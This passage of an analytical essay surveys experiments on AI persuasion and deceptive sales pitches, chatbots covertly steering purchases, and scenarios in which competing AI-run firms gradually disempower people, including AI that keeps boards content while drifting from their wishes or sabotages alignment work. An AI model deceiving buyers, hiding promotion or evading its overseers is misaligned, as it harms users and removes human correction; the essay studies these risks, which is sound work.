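The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. For example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. The trained model's pitch promoted the case's soft and flexible silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

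The effects are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, where the rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but these come from different training variants. The variant with the 6.3 per cent gain had only a 5.7 per cent rise in deception. For Llama in the table, the increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still increased, but election disinformation did not increase on average.

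Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. They said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't actually buy anything. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn what an audience responds to, and that it may become somewhat dishonest in the process. It doesn't show that the audience's wants changed, because only the models were trained.

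Social media feeds have optimised for people's reactions for years. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose in early 2023 with those in a chronological feed, and asked users what they thought of both. The ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, so engagement was a poor proxy for what they said they wanted. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may have shown people more posts from their own political side. The study did not measure whether the feed also changed people's tastes.

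### Steering a purchase

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers. They were asked to pick a book they expected to receive from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the books on offer to be "sponsored".

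| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 27% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 41% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. Among people whose chatbot openly promoted books without labels, only 22 per cent reported noticing any bias. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success was more closely associated with making the alternatives sound worse, by adding caveats or describing them flatly. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used.

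Participants could then keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because people stood by promoted books as readily as others stood by their own choices. But the result also suggests that the chatbots didn't make people want a book more than the search page did. Roughly two thirds of participants preferred a dollar, although books in the catalogue cost 7.40 dollars on average.

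The chatbots therefore changed which book people chose more than how much they wanted one, which is valuable to a publisher but nearly worthless to a GDP maximiser. The study covered only a single session and one cheap type of product, and participants weren't spending their own money. People might be more careful when buying a car, or less careful with an assistant they had trusted for years.

### Better than debaters and fundraisers

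The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders covers politics and charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

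Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Professional canvassers moved theirs by 6.9 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

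The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment was closer to selling. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then could give any part of a one-pound bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was clearly better at getting people to give, though the bonus was small and the researchers had only just given it to them.

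### Why a purchase stops being evidence

Economists usually treat willingness to pay as evidence of welfare. If somebody freely pays 28 euros for a gadget, she presumably values it at least that much. This inference works only if her valuation doesn't depend on the seller's efforts to change it.

Suppose a gadget costs 20 euros to make and a customer would pay at most 15, so nobody sells her one. A company then spends 5 euros on an AI campaign that raises the most she would pay to 30, and sells her the gadget for 28. The usual calculation uses her new valuation, so she gains 2 euros and the company gains 3, a combined gain of 5. By her earlier valuation, the company has spent 25 euros to supply something worth 15, a combined loss of 10.

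People's earlier valuations aren't always better than their later ones. Someone who had never read a novel might have paid nothing for Jane Austen, and learned only later what she had been missing. The payment looks the same whether the seller informed the customer or manipulated her.

Anna's longer working week has the same problem. Moving from 40 to 60 hours is as bad, by her original tastes, as losing about 8 per cent of both her goods and her free time. Moving back would be exactly as bad by her new tastes. An economist who looked only at her choices would see her doing what she preferred both before and after the change. Her spending can't show whether she has been harmed if she is content.

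The persuasion experiments suggest the difficulty is real. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones, and they were bad at telling when their partner had made things up. If buyers react the same way, a rise in what they will pay is weak evidence of how well the product suits them.

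Salvi and colleagues tested purchases by explaining to buyers how the seller had influenced them and asking whether they still wanted what they had chosen. When people learned which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Among people who used the search page, it barely changed. Most of those who had kept a promoted book still wanted it, so the chatbots hadn't simply tricked them. But the test works only for influence that somebody can identify and explain, which would be much harder after ten years with the same assistant.

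### Would it last, and would it spread?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. A median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

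A single conversation therefore changes people only slightly in the long run. A shopping assistant could talk to Anna every day, but nobody knows how the effects would add up. Twelve conversations would move her by about 23 points if each added a lasting shift of 1.9 points, but only 1.9 points in total if each just renewed the same shift.

A seller may not need to make a lasting change to Anna's tastes, because it can persuade her again every Sunday. But then her old tastes would return if she stopped using the assistant, and society could recover fairly easily by restricting such assistants. The scenario is more worrying if people no longer want the life they had before, but no experiment here comes close to showing that this would happen.

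None of them shows a change across a whole society either. They test persuasion on people separately, while everyone else's habits stay the same. Hayek expected the example of other consumers to protect people from any one seller. But if a single system influenced most of Anna's neighbours, their example would push her in the same direction. The effect would also be harder to measure, since there would be no unaffected group to compare her with.

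History gives some reason to doubt that sellers can reshape a society so thoroughly. Working hours in rich countries fell substantially during the twentieth century, even as advertising became a huge industry. People chose more free time over some of the extra income they could have earned, which is the opposite of what happens to Anna. Advertisers' methods were much cruder than a personal AI's, but they had decades and enormous budgets.

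People could also have AI working for them. El and Zou describe a market in which a buyer's assistant reads the pitches that a seller's AI has written. Anna's assistant could check whether the watch case was silicone, and remind her that she had meant to go for a walk. But AI is expensive to run, and Salvi and colleagues point out that this gives its providers a strong incentive to take money from advertisers.

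## Could competition produce the same society with no AI aiming at it?

In the competitive version of the scenario, nobody sets a target for society as a whole. Companies buy whatever software keeps them in business. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks these purchases could lead to an economy that produces more and more and eventually has no place for people. He describes how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the post that introduced the production web. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and owners hold power rather than one.

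### The production web, step by step

In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and rival software firms turn it into a management assistant. It analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also manage staff directly and settle conflicts between them. Companies that manage without it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

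The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals at once, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities supply a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything. Together they no longer need anything from outside the web. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years most of the companies have retired all their human workers with very generous packages.

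People are doing well at this point, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies have switched to digital currencies, since banks run by humans are too slow, and regulators have lost the payment records they used to audit. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can win a court case against the companies, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting more for less.

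By the time everybody agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep anyone happy, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humanity dies out.

Critch says one could loosely describe each company's objective as maximising production in its own industry. None of the companies aims at GDP, but in one variant some countries loosen their rules to attract them, and those countries' GDP and exports boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their own rules or lose influence. Governments end up competing for output, much as they would if told to maximise it.

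### Why it doesn't matter who goes first

Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. He calls this kind of development a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step and recovers if somebody interrupts it.

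His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Critch compares it to a control loop that keeps favouring faster production over slower. If a government shut down the leading management-software company, rivals would take over its customers.

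One kind of remedy is to make sure that every AI system strongly prefers not to push people aside. Another is to reduce the competitive pressure, for example by getting competitors to agree on limits. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, but he doesn't say how much pressure would be tolerable.

Critch wrote all three versions, so their similar endings illustrate his idea but are not evidence for it. The evidence has to come from how strong competition really is. One admirer of the post objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Companies can stay inefficient for decades if they are big enough, and customers sometimes punish firms for automating. This would slow the process, and might stop it in industries where customers care who serves them.

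### Why the economy has served people so far

Four years later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave a more general economic argument. Households do most of the spending in the American economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. Most production is therefore by people and for people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money and she has earned some herself.

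On this view, the economy serves people partly because they deliberately steer it, through strikes, boycotts and choices about where to work, but mostly because it needs their work and spending. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen an economy that didn't need people. If AI did the work, wages would stop being the main way money reached households, and households would have less influence over what companies made. AI might also make more of the decisions about investment and shopping.

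Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over only narrow tasks, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do nearly all cognitive work. In their simplified model of the transition, wages rise at first and then collapse before the last tasks are automated, so a long period of good pay would not show that workers were safe.

They list four incentives that would push companies in this direction:

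- *Competitive pressure.* AI may come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, so a company that insists on checking them all falls behind.
- *Scalability.* Training a surgeon or an engineer takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Investors will prefer businesses that can grow this way.
- *Gaps in regulation.* Employers pay social contributions and have to observe minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI.
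- *Anticipatory disinvestment.* If people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, and employers stop paying for training. This produces the shortage of skilled people that makes the AI necessary.

The third incentive can make a company automate even when the AI uses more resources than a worker would. Suppose a worker earns 100 and costs her employer 125 including contributions, while an AI costs 115. The company saves 10 by switching, although the AI costs more than the worker's wage. A parliament could remove this incentive fairly easily by taxing wages less or AI more, but the first two incentives would remain.

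Pensioners are an awkward case for the argument, because rich countries spend a great deal on them even though they no longer work. One reason is that today's workers expect the same treatment later, and that would no longer apply if there were no workers. But pensioners also vote, and governments might keep paying people who could vote them out. The economic argument therefore depends on what happens to the state, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as part of the same problem.

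The scenario in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) doesn't require fully automated companies from the start. The paper suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team may win business by working faster, even if its output reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from those values while people were still doing some of it.

The change might also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models companies that can combine people and machines. Under some conditions, the human share of each company's work falls smoothly as AI improves. But if some companies employ only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in AI can suddenly put all the human-only companies out of business. Steady employment statistics would give little warning of such a collapse.

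### Where would the profits go?

Paul Christiano made the main objection to Critch's story in the discussion under the post. He argued that an automated company that truly served the shareholders who own it would trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, just as in the story. But it would then pay out the proceeds to the shareholders or ask them what to do with the money. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it did to secure electricity for its factories. Its AI chief executive would also warn the board while there was still time to act.

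The companies in the story do none of this. Christiano concluded that their AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the systems don't do what their owners want. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed and found it very hard to imagine the story without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments, since well-advised governments would step in. But he granted that competition is the main reason anybody would give poorly aligned systems so much freedom.

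Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly so the directors can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement. Small errors also accumulate, he argued, much as they would in Scott Alexander's example of a mine a hundred companies away from any human customer.

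Christiano answered that a system which keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. They were therefore arguing partly about what "misalignment" means, but they also disagreed more substantially about how much a company would lose by keeping its AI under control. Another participant suggested that this depends on how much effort it takes to check the system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and boards are skipping an easy precaution. If checking takes nearly as much effort as training, the problem is mainly technical.

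In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, every firm serves its owner faithfully, so misalignment plays no part. The table extends the earlier seven-firm example to other numbers of firms.

| Firms in the market | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1 |
| 2 | 53% | +4.6 |
| 7 | 65% | +1.6 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

A monopolist stops automating at the best level, because it bears the whole loss of sales. With very many firms, automation goes twice as far and the owners gain nothing from it. So Critch is right that competition alone can lead perfectly loyal companies to a result that all their owners regret. But the owners in this model still receive whatever profit there is and still control their firms, so the model doesn't explain how they could lose both.

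Critch proposed another mechanism, in which two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares only about growth emerges within one of them. The group's methods make that culture more productive, so the other culture copies them. The growth-minded groups in both cultures then cooperate easily, because they want the same simple thing, and together they overwhelm the two cultures.

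Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. If American and Chinese manufacturers of some product shared their discoveries, they might well produce more of it. But an American firm that gave its discoveries away would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the firms that shared. Critch pointed out that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but people who care about other things can make the same deal, so this remains the least convincing part of Critch's argument.

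### Saving 95 per cent when everyone else saves 99

The two also disagreed about whether owners who spend money on human purposes would lose out to owners who reinvest everything. Christiano thought they would, but extremely slowly. He estimated that if everybody else saved 99 per cent of their income and he saved 95 per cent, his share of the world would have roughly halved by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

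The fall is smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to saving. When everybody else's wealth has multiplied by 10,000, his has multiplied by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900. His share is then 69 per cent of what it was. For any saving rate *s*, the remaining fraction of the original share is

10,000^(s/0.99 − 1)

| You save | Your wealth multiplies by | Your share, compared with the start |
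|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700 | 17% |
| 50% | 105 | 1% |
| 0% | 1 | 0.01% |

Christiano's estimate was therefore too pessimistic for his own argument. But somebody who saves half, which is far more than most families save today, becomes 105 times richer and keeps only about 1 per cent of their original share.

A fixed saving rate is a rather strange assumption, though, because someone who always spends half of a growing income ends up spending 105 times as much as at the start. Suppose instead that a family lives on 100 units of income from machines, earns no wages, and spends the same amount every year.

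| Yearly spending | When the economy has grown 10,000 times |
|---|---|
| 50 | Income is about 5,500 times higher, and the share is 55% of its start |
| 95 | Income is about 550 times higher, and the share is 5.5% |
| 100 | Income is unchanged, and the share is 0.01% |
| 110 | The family owns nothing |

The last family has to sell machines to live. It has none left by the time the economy has grown about elevenfold, which takes roughly ten years at the 25 per cent growth of the earlier examples. Families that start with slightly more than they need end up far richer than families that start with slightly less, even though they were almost equal at the start.

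Christiano is therefore right about people who own enough at the start. They can spend generously on human purposes, and competitors who spend nothing will not push them out in any period worth worrying about. Critch accepted that supporting people costs very little in the long run. But the calculation does not show that people who live on wages and own little would be secure. Christiano noted that taxes usually move far more money from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving do, and asked what happened to taxes in Critch's story. For most people, taxes of this kind matter more than their saving rate.

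The same formula works for anything else that slows an owner's growth, including keeping control of an AI. If checking the AI's decisions makes a company grow 1 per cent more slowly than its rivals (24.75 per cent a year instead of 25, for example), the company keeps 91 per cent of its share. If it grows a fifth more slowly, it keeps 16 per cent, and if it grows half as fast, it keeps 1 per cent. Christiano expects the disadvantage of preserving human values to be extremely small, unless aligning a single AI turns out to be hard. Critch expects it to be large, because rivals would have to coordinate. Neither measured it, and the saving-rate arithmetic doesn't show which of them is right.

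Competition gives owners a reason to accept AI that they only partly control. But for the economy to stop serving them, the AI has to be misaligned, or the owners have to lose control in some other way.

### What economists and other critics have replied

*Gradual Disempowerment* met the same objection as Critch's story. A commenter on the paper expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders, who could spend it on art or anything else they liked. Tom Davidson developed the point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. He concludes that economic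 power would become concentrated among a few people, which is a serious danger but different from the one *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

Kulveit answered that income collected in somebody's name doesn't always give that person any say over it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to use the money, as he could centuries ago. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose this power without conflict. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that a nominal owner can end up powerless, but it is poor evidence that this happens without conflict.

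Owners might also give up control knowingly. One of the paper's authors imagines someone accepting a deal in which an AI gives him a century of wealth and power, as promised, and then takes over everything he owns. If enough people took such a deal, the rest would come under pressure to do the same, because they would need power now to have any later.

Economists have mostly asked who would own the machines. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or their heirs, and especially to those who save most. They see a global and steeply progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop this, unless the rich become unusually generous. The machines' owners are human, but those who end up richest behave much like maximisers. The process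 could be slow. If half of all wealth belonged to people who save 99 per cent and half to people who save 95 per cent, the split would be only 59 to 41 after the first group's wealth had grown 10,000 times.

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income would rise if machines could easily replace workers. But in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* he objects that this part of the argument covers only technology and omits the supply of and demand for capital. How much people save depends partly on the return, so we can't assume that the rich will reinvest nearly everything forever.

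Workers might even receive a larger share of income than they do now. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which people enjoy machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But people tire of the goods as they get more of them, so their price falls faster than the quantity rises. With one unit of human services, spending divides as follows.

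| Machine-made goods, K | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) proposes Starbucks as an early test of this, because machines have long been able to make coffee and the chain has automated more and more of the work. If customers only wanted the drink, its baristas should be among the first workers to lose their jobs.

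The example depends on who is buying. People get tired of buying more goods, but a company that buys robots to build more robots doesn't. If such companies do most of the spending, human services stay a tiny part of the economy, however much human customers like them.

Kulveit thinks that models like these assume away the hard part. In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he writes that they usually assume secure property rights and stable human preferences, and treat AI as property rather than as something that might own capital and spend money itself. He illustrates the danger with a conclusion that needs ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. Such a conclusion holds in only 0.6 per cent of cases. An economist replying to the essay largely agreed, and added that journals make it very hard to publish work that questions such modelling traditions.

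This criticism also applies to his own side, because the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires several things to go wrong together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt the process long before companies stopped needing people.

Davidson's essay also describes what may be the most plausible version of the story. About twenty companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they don't quite serve people's interests either. Owners who use them get ahead of owners who hesitate, and then adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that an AI is entitled to pursue its own projects, or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. Many prefer an AI that plays down the risks.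 More cautious people have to use the same systems to keep up.

He doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for so long. Companies would have millions of capable systems working on alignment for years. If these systems were reasonably well aligned, they would probably help to make their successors better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover. The slow version requires systems aligned well enough not to rebel, and customers who have stopped asking for anything better.

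## What would make such an economy hard to reverse?

People who have stopped asking for anything better could start asking again. "Locked in" can describe very different situations, though, and how much they could change would depend on what they had given up in the meantime.

A change is *costly* to reverse when the people who want to reverse it can do so with enough money and effort, as Sweden did when it switched the side of the road it drives on. It is *out of reach* when those people lack the power to reverse it, though others may have that power or they may gain it later. East Germans, for example, had no power to open the Berlin Wall in 1975 but opened it in 1989. A change is *permanent* when nobody will ever be able to reverse it.

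Researchers who write about lock-in often mean something close to permanence. Under one definition in the survey *What is lock-in?*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The definition applies whether or not anybody objects, so a permanent ban on slavery would qualify. In the GDP scenario people do object, and reversing the economy depends on whether they can act on their objections.

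### Food, power and forgotten skills

Suppose automated farms, lorries and power stations supply a whole country, which has three months of food in store. If it switched the system off all at once, the food would run out, because building a replacement that people can run takes years. But it could replace a tenth of the system each year. A determined majority could manage this, though food would be more expensive for ten years and several governments in a row would have to keep to the plan.

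Such an economy would be hard to reverse if whoever runs the system could threaten to stop it. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes an AI industry that could launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access to critical software. A government with three months of food would probably give in. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which people's share of spending shrinks and companies may stop maintaining the supply chains that serve only people, leaving less and less for a government to take over.

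Lost skills could also make such an economy hard to reverse. Carvalho expects that people who compete with AI may put less effort into learning and have fewer successful people to learn from, though he presents this as part of an unlikely worst case. Losing skills would also take time. If hospitals stopped training surgeons, and surgeons worked for forty years, about half of today's surgeons would still be working after twenty years and could teach others, but after forty years nobody could.

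People can usually recover a skill they have lost. In the 2000s the United States found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers worked it out again, but only after years of delay. An AI that could operate on patients could presumably also teach surgery, unless its owner refused. Lost skills alone therefore make reversal slow and expensive, and they make it harder to resist a supplier who threatens to stop deliveries.

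### States that live on AI profits

A government could organise a reversal, but it might have little reason to if its revenue no longer depended on people's work. Most governments now raise revenue largely by taxing wages and the things people buy with them. Schools, roads and fair courts make citizens more productive, so they partly pay for themselves. If AI did the work, the revenue would come from AI companies, and educating citizens would no longer add to it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago suggests watching the sources of tax revenue for signs of it. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5 per cent in the United States.

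The name alludes to the *resource curse*, the idea that oil and other natural resources harm the countries that have them. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the political side of the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a state with oil money can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Political scientists call such a state a *rentier state*.

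Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries couldn't distort the result. They found no such effect. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s.

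Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least 100 dollars of oil and gas per person a year became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a threshold of 500 dollars, the rate was five times as high.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry, mostly between 1973 and 1976, and the profit went to them.

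Smith and Waldner doubt that this is a general rule. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, democratised at the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner find the resource curse almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and think oil may even have helped new democracies elsewhere to last. Ross, who co-wrote the reanalysis, reports in a 2018 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that most published studies fit the idea of a curse but disagree considerably about how it works.

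If Andersen and Ross are right, the intelligence curse would depend on which governments could tax AI. Most countries have no leading AI company. If the profits went to firms in the United States and China, other governments would lose income tax revenue and gain little in return, so they would be poor rather than financially independent of their citizens.

The studies also mostly examine whether oil keeps existing dictatorships in place. They provide much less evidence about whether a democracy would decay if its revenue no longer came from its citizens. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them.

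Rulers with oil money do not always neglect the population. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much to spend on welfare based partly on how threatened they feel.

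AI may differ most from oil in how it affects the threat of revolt. Carvalho thinks rich countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. Even totalitarian states have needed police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated surveillance and weapons would reduce this dependence, which would give rulers less reason to fear a revolt. The evidence from oil suggests that reversal can remain impossible for decades in some autocracies, but not that it remains so permanently, since several oil states did change. Those states all needed human soldiers, however, so an economy run with AI might be harder to reverse.

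### When one institution is supposed to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that people usually count on to keep institutions in check. Parliament can check companies by regulating them, for example, and newspapers can check parliament by embarrassing it. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public opinion on smoking.

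Even a well-meant correction can weaken another safeguard. If wages collapse and the government replaces them with a basic income, it prevents poverty, but citizens who once funded the government through taxes now depend on its payments. If voters later want to reverse course, they have to confront the institution that pays for their food. Similarly, if the state regulates AI-made films and news to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see. Giving voters more direct control over the state also carries a risk, because AI assistants may have shaped what the voters want.

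Kulveit and colleagues also think harmful ideas could do more damage. In the past, a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without being harmed by it.

All this could make such an economy impossible to reverse, because it weakens the institutions that people would use to reverse it. But the argument is qualitative, and in its own example, doctors, courts and politicians eventually beat a very rich tobacco industry. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than two thirds since the mid-1960s. However, few of the people who beat the industry depended on it for their livelihood, whereas they might depend on AI.

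### Rivalry between states

A country that wants to turn back risks falling behind its neighbours. Suppose two countries have equally large economies. One automates fully and grows by 25 per cent a year, while the other holds back and grows by 5 per cent. The second economy is 16 per cent smaller than the first after one year and about 83 per cent smaller after ten. A short pause therefore leaves a country only a little behind, but a country that holds back for long may be unable to defend itself. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least say.

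Rivalry between countries prevents any one of them from reversing such an economy alone, even when citizens in all of them want to. They could still reverse it together, and an agreement between two or three leading powers might be enough. Rivalry also isn't necessarily permanent, because alliances change and one side may win.

### Institutions that don't grow old

Human institutions change partly because the people in them die and their successors have other priorities. Officials also reinterpret old rules, and soldiers occasionally side with protesters. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. An institution run by AI could preserve a detailed statement of its goals and pursue them for millions of years or longer.

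The argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly and check the copies against each other. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted each year. A single copy would last about a thousand years on average. If the institution keeps five copies and repairs them every year by majority vote, the instruction is lost only when at least three fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that in any given year is about 1 in 100 million.

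The institution could do something similar with the AI systems that interpret the instruction. If they began to drift, the institution could restart an unchanged older version and ask whether that version still approved of what they were doing. It could also spread copies over many places to survive disasters. To prevent a revolt, it could use AI systems that shared its goals as police and soldiers.

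Keeping copies of an AI's instructions can protect them from being changed, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the original. It would protect an instruction to maximise output just as well as a bill of rights.

An institution that uses AI to pursue a fixed goal is the only mechanism discussed here that could make such an economy permanent, but it would be hard to set up. The institution would need more economic and military power than all its opponents combined, and its AI would have to keep pursuing the same goal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. People able to fix a goal for millions of years would also have to choose GDP, which would be a foolish choice. However, a misaligned AI might protect a bad goal without their help, because changing the goal would usually make the AI less likely to achieve the original one.

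Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. "AGI and Lock-in" later provided a much fuller argument, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

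The mechanism fits the single-maximiser version best, because in the competitive version there is no shared goal to preserve until one competitor wins or the rivals unite. One remedy, a treaty strong enough to bind every state, could stop the race for output, but it could also make a mistake permanent if AI enforced it and nobody could amend it.

### Would governments step in?

Shulman made the best case that people would stop the process in time, in the discussion under Critch's post on the production web. He argued that major powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If AI systems are honest enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, they will tell governments that it would kill everyone, including the leaders. A few powers could then force a slowdown,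 because they could accept large losses and still be ahead of everybody else. Shulman added that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before those powers could block them.

Another participant wondered whether leaders might trust AI with military decisions it was bad at, so that both sides ended up in a war neither wanted. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger, but the participant was less sure that leaders would check.

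Shulman expected governments to respond as they do to nuclear war rather than to climate change, because their own survival would be at stake. That is plausible for Critch's story, in which everybody dies, but less so for an economy that keeps people comfortable while taking away their say. An honest adviser would report that output was rising, that no lives were in immediate danger and that citizens had slightly less influence than last year. A president could hear this and do nothing. Some leaders might even welcome such an economy, since they would be the last to lose their influence.

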